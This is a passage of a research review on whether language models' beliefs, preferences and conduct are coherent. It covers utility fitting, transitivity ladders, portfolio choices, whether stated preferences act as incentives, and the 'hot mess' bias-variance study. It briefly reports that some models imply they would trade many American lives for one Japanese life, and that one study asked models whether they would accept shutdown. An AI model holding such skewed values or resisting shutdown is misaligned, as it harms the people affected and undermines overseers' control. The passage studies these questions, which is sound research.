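He also found that training on facts alone made the small model less coherent about comparisons such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C". The average profit from those comparisons rose from 0.004 to 0.020. Better performance on a task can therefore come with less coherence elsewhere. But Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, not for consistency, and found that it also became more consistent.

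A model trained on writing by authors who disagree, such as the two newspapers with different recession forecasts, can give conflicting answers. Dragonevskiy calculates what a bookmaker could gain from this. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and write formally 80% of the time, while the other half deny it and write informally 80% of the time. The best predictor of their writing gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after formal text and 0.2 after informal text. If users treat these numbers as the model's own belief, a bookmaker can buy a ticket at 20 cents after informal text and sell it at 80 cents after formal text. More data of the same kind won't remove the gap, because the predictor is already optimal.

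Bengio and colleagues propose a goal-free predictor, which the research organisation LawZero calls Scientist AI, that would address this problem by changing the training data. They would convert most texts into records of who claimed what, and where, and reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, completed computations, proven results and hypotheses. A model trained on such data could learn that a newspaper predicted a recession without treating a recession as likely whenever it reads text in that newspaper's style. Training would also penalise inconsistencies between the model's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

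The law of total probability requires the predictor's direct answers to match those it reaches by averaging over possible explanations. Potash's results indicate how far models without this training are from that standard. A persistent gap of 0.35 in log-odds could raise an estimated 10% risk of harm to about 14%, which would change a guardrail's decision if its threshold lay between the two. The gaps differ from question to question, so a developer can't remove them with one fixed correction. Averaging over explanations also wouldn't reliably make today's models more accurate, since the averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases in Potash's tests.

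If coherence has to be trained for, whether capable agents will be coherent depends on what developers measure. Yudkowsky's version of the forecast allows for this, because he counts developers' efforts to remove flaws as part of the optimisation. But a developer who scores only completed tasks has no direct reason to compare a model's answers across sessions, so conflicts between them could persist as the model becomes more capable. A developer who builds a safety system on the model's probabilities would need to test that the probabilities are consistent with one another and still accurate.

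## Tests of language models' preferences and consistency of conduct

Researchers can also test whether a model's preferences are consistent, without judging whether they are good. They ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then check whether a single utility function could account for its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind, found that the choices of more capable models fit a single utility function more closely. Later researchers have asked harder questions, and some have studied models' behavior as well as their stated preferences.

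### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". A model's answer can vary between attempts and can depend on which outcome comes first, so they asked repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

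They then fitted a random utility model, which treats every answer as a comparison between two noisy scores. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1, the formula predicts that the model will pick the better one about 76% of the time. The more accurately the formula predicts choices the researchers left out of the fitting, the more the model resembles an agent with a utility function and some noise.

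The formula's accuracy rose with models' scores on a general knowledge test. Cycles became rarer and made up less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models. An agent that tossed a coin for every choice would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. But 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so even a 1% rate would leave over 200,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one to exploit the model. A model can also avoid cycles without having anything like values, for example by always picking the shorter description.

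Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility more directly. They fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two values were closer in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, one such lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and its prizes were wins by particular candidates. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

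One of their findings suggests a lack of coherence. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, since it values them at $470 and $455. A year later, when the $1,000 is available immediately, it will want to reverse that choice and may pay to do so. The researchers compared delayed sums only with immediate ones, so they didn't test whether the models would reverse their choices.

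*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured cycles again in 20 models. On Quora questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured one answer position, whatever the options were, and these were more likely to have cyclic preferences. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions and −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. With 13 models, a correlation as small as the one on GDPval could easily be due to chance. The paper treats the full results as more representative, since a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from a habit of picking "A" or from conflicting values. But if more capable models have fewer cycles mainly because they lack that habit, the trend may not continue among strong models that never had it.

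### Why decisiveness is not completeness

More capable models also picked the same outcome more consistently when a question was repeated. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. However, an agent that is indifferent between two options still satisfies the completeness axiom, so becoming less indifferent doesn't bring it closer to satisfying the axiom.

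Repeated forced choices between the same two options can't show whether a model has a preferential gap. If a model picks a Fabergé egg over a wedding album half the time, it may be indifferent, it may have a gap, or it may always pick the option labelled "A". If it picks the egg every time, it may prefer the egg, or it may have no preference and make the same arbitrary choice each time. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the options, for example by adding a dollar to the egg.

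### Improving one option in steps

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, varying one relevant property. The versions of an outcome about a generator, for example, might range from a poor-quality one to an excellent one. They kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders" after people and another model had checked them. They then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times.

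This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven versions beat one fixed statement. If a model prefers the original generator to a free holiday, it should also prefer a better generator to the holiday. A curve therefore passes the main test, strict monotonicity, only if it never falls from one step to the next. The table gives the share of curves that passed and the share with a statistically clear trend across the steps, for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

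| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% | 90% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |

The test is strict because one small dip at any of a curve's six steps fails the whole curve. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a 74% pass rate would mean a dip at only about one step in twenty, and a 25% pass rate would mean a dip at about one in five.

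Ajayi and colleagues also report less strict measures, on which the models do well. On average, the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in a model's choices. In about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices the researchers had held back. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The models evidently recognise the improvements and usually respond to them in the right direction, but not reliably enough to keep every comparison in order.

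Reasoning raised the pass rate of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered that of GLM-4.5. Among the GPT-5.4 models, size had no consistent effect, and Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent.

The trend columns suggest another reason for caution. Reasoning made clear trends less common in all six models. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the fewest clear trends. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% throughout passes the test, so a model can raise its score by always choosing the same option, however much one of them improves. This may be sensible, since no improvement to a generator could outweigh a war. But part of the gain may come from more uniform answers to lopsided choices, with no gain in consistency where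 the options are close.

Ajayi and colleagues describe a dip as a failure of transitivity. If a model picks the better generator over the ordinary one, the ordinary one over the holiday, and the holiday over the better generator, its choices form a cycle. But a preferential gap between generators and holidays could produce the same choices, because the model would then pick arbitrarily whenever the holiday was an option. The agents Thornley hopes to build might therefore fail this test while still avoiding every losing trade.

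The ladder results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot in appeal, which makes them easy to rank consistently. The steps of a ladder differ only slightly, so a small fluctuation can reverse their order. The agent would therefore probably lose little in any single trade that exploited such a reversal, though a trader might be able to repeat the trade.

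### Reordering and extending the menu

Investment choices are easier to rank because a few numbers describe each option completely. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their average return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. All 12 consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.86 to 1, and 11 of the 12 scored at least 0.95.

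A simple utility function fitted most of the models' choices well. It gives a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, a value of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates of β ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. With the lowest, a portfolio that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40% is worth more than one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. With the highest, it is worth less. Two models can therefore both be coherent and still invest the same client's savings very differently. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched both.

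The models did much worse when the researchers changed features of the menu that shouldn't matter. Shown the same portfolio as both option A and option B, nine of the 12 scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means picking each equally often. This does no harm in itself, because an agent may break a tie however it likes. It matters when the options differ slightly. Suppose a model picks portfolio X 90% of the time when X is option A, but only 30% of the time when X is option B. Buchanan and Foster cancel out the effect of position by averaging the log-odds for X over the two orders, which here gives

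½ × (ln(0.9/0.1) + ln(0.3/0.7)) = ½ × (2.20 − 0.85) ≈ 0.67

or a preference for X of about 66%. Their transitivity scores describe preferences corrected in this way. A trader dealing with the model would face the uncorrected ones, and could steer it towards X or away from it by choosing the order. Buchanan and Foster found that the instability showed only near indifference, which limits what each swap could cost.

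Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and no model came close to a perfect score. A standard statistical model of choice requires these odds to stay fixed, but expected utility theory requires only that the extra option leave the ranking of the original two unchanged. The rankings were fairly stable.

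Buchanan and Foster also report near-perfect "completeness" for most of the models, but their index measures how reliably a model answers with one of the permitted letters, not whether it can compare two portfolios. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens.

### Whether preferences affect a model's work

Consistent answers to questions about outcomes would matter more if the same preferences guided a model's work. Some of the preferences fitted to these answers are alarming. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences act as incentives by offering models rewards for good writing, chosen from the outcomes they had ranked highly.

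The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: countries, religions, animal species and public policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94% of the held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people of a given nationality. The prompts came in pairs, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

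| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Larger differences in utility didn't help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. But the models could write better, since telling them to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

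An expected utility maximiser that valued the reward, believed the sponsor and knew how to write a better essay should have written one, so the models must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. They may not have believed the sponsor, as a person might not. The stated consequences had some effect, since the models wrote worse essays for harmful causes, but developers had probably trained them to avoid those causes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that it will work to bring those outcomes about. Because of the cost, they didn't test the most advanced models.

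They also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore best predict behaviour that is itself a choice between outcomes, as in the question about the burning museum. In medical decisions, by contrast, the best models' stated probabilities predicted their actions fairly well. An agent could therefore act on coherent beliefs without acting on its ranking of outcomes, even if that ranking is also coherent.

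### Errors that differ between attempts

Other researchers have measured consistency of conduct by giving a model the same task many times. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, according to which more intelligent entities behave less coherently and fit a single goal less well. If so, a highly capable AI system that went wrong would be more likely to blunder than to pursue a mistaken goal with great skill. He and his co-authors, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting models' errors into two parts:

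error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. In the following invented example, four models each estimate a delivery time twice. The true time is 50 minutes.

| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
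|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 58 and 62 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| 40 and 62 | 1 | 121 | 122 | 99% |
| 49 and 51 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For multiple-choice questions, they used a surprisal-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

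Hägele and colleagues found most clearly that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning and in software tasks that took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so they compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget lets a model catch more of its own mistakes. Averaging the answers from several attempts also helped, since averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent can't average over attempts in this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

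Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

In an artificial task, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias again shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

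Sohl-Dickstein's original article includes a survey in which four people listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. These rankings are the opinions of 11 people, and the question about coherence combined several ideas, including having a single fixed utility function and not undermining oneself. A large company's behavior may fit a single goal less well than a worm's because the company pursues more goals, even if it wastes no more of its effort.

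### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with tiny errors can get a very high incoherence score, as in the last row of the table, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero. He also argues that the experiments on size gave mixed results that leaned against the headline claim, and that a small network's failure to reach the bottom of a bowl shows a lack of ability rather than a mistaken goal.

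In a reply, the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post but defended the findings. He argued that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings that tested this, though one of the two was the survey. He also pointed out that AI companies work hard to reduce errors but make no meaningful effort to control how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance.

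*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a separate objection to the finding about length, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts at the same question would vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

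Even a perfect measure of variance wouldn't show whether an agent violates the axioms. A taxi passenger who goes round the same circle of cities every time has no variance, yet her preferences are cyclic. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses her moves at random because predictable players lose, and her preferences may be coherent. Bias doesn't show whether an agent violates the axioms either, because it measures distance from the answer the researchers wanted. An agent that flawlessly pursued some other goal would have a large bias and satisfy every axiom.

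Scattered errors are also compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast, since a blunder that appears in one attempt out of thirty is hard to foresee.

Statisticians have ways to test transitivity when choices vary. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used two. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture model instead supposes that the agent draws a complete ranking at random on each attempt and follows it. For any three options, the probabilities must then satisfy

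P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

An agent can violate weak stochastic transitivity and still satisfy the mixture model. Suppose that on each attempt a language model adopts the ranking of Alice, Bob or Carol, the three directors whose votes went in a circle, with equal probability. It will pick Hull over Leeds, Leeds over Derby and Derby over Hull two thirds of the time each, so its majority choices form a cycle. But 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the most the mixture model allows, and its ranking on any single attempt contains no cycle.

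Song and colleagues gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models 60,000 choices between gambles that psychologists had designed to test people. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons, all involving versions that the developer had trained further for conversation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments about seven moral principles fit one fixed ranking at least half the time, and also applies a stricter standard of at least 90% of the time. A model that followed its ranking in 70% of attempts at every comparison would meet only the first standard.

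Variation between attempts can still cost money when several copies of a model work for the same owner. Suppose one copy prefers a site in Hull to one in Leeds, so it sells an option on the Leeds site and buys one on the Hull site. Another copy with the opposite preference may reverse the trade the next day, and the owner then pays legal fees twice even though each copy's preferences are coherent. A company that runs thousands of copies therefore has a reason to reduce this variation, even if no single copy could be exploited by a money pump.

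Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, so their results describe models several generations old. In the ladder tests, reasoning made most of the newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, more consistent. But those tests compared reasoning with no reasoning, and they measured whether choices stayed in order, not how scattered the errors were. Potash compared longer with shorter reasoning in still newer models and found no clear effect on the coherence of their probabilities. To learn whether long tasks still make errors more scattered, researchers would need to repeat Hägele and colleagues' measurements on current agents, preferably on work that takes hours and involves actions the agent can't undo.
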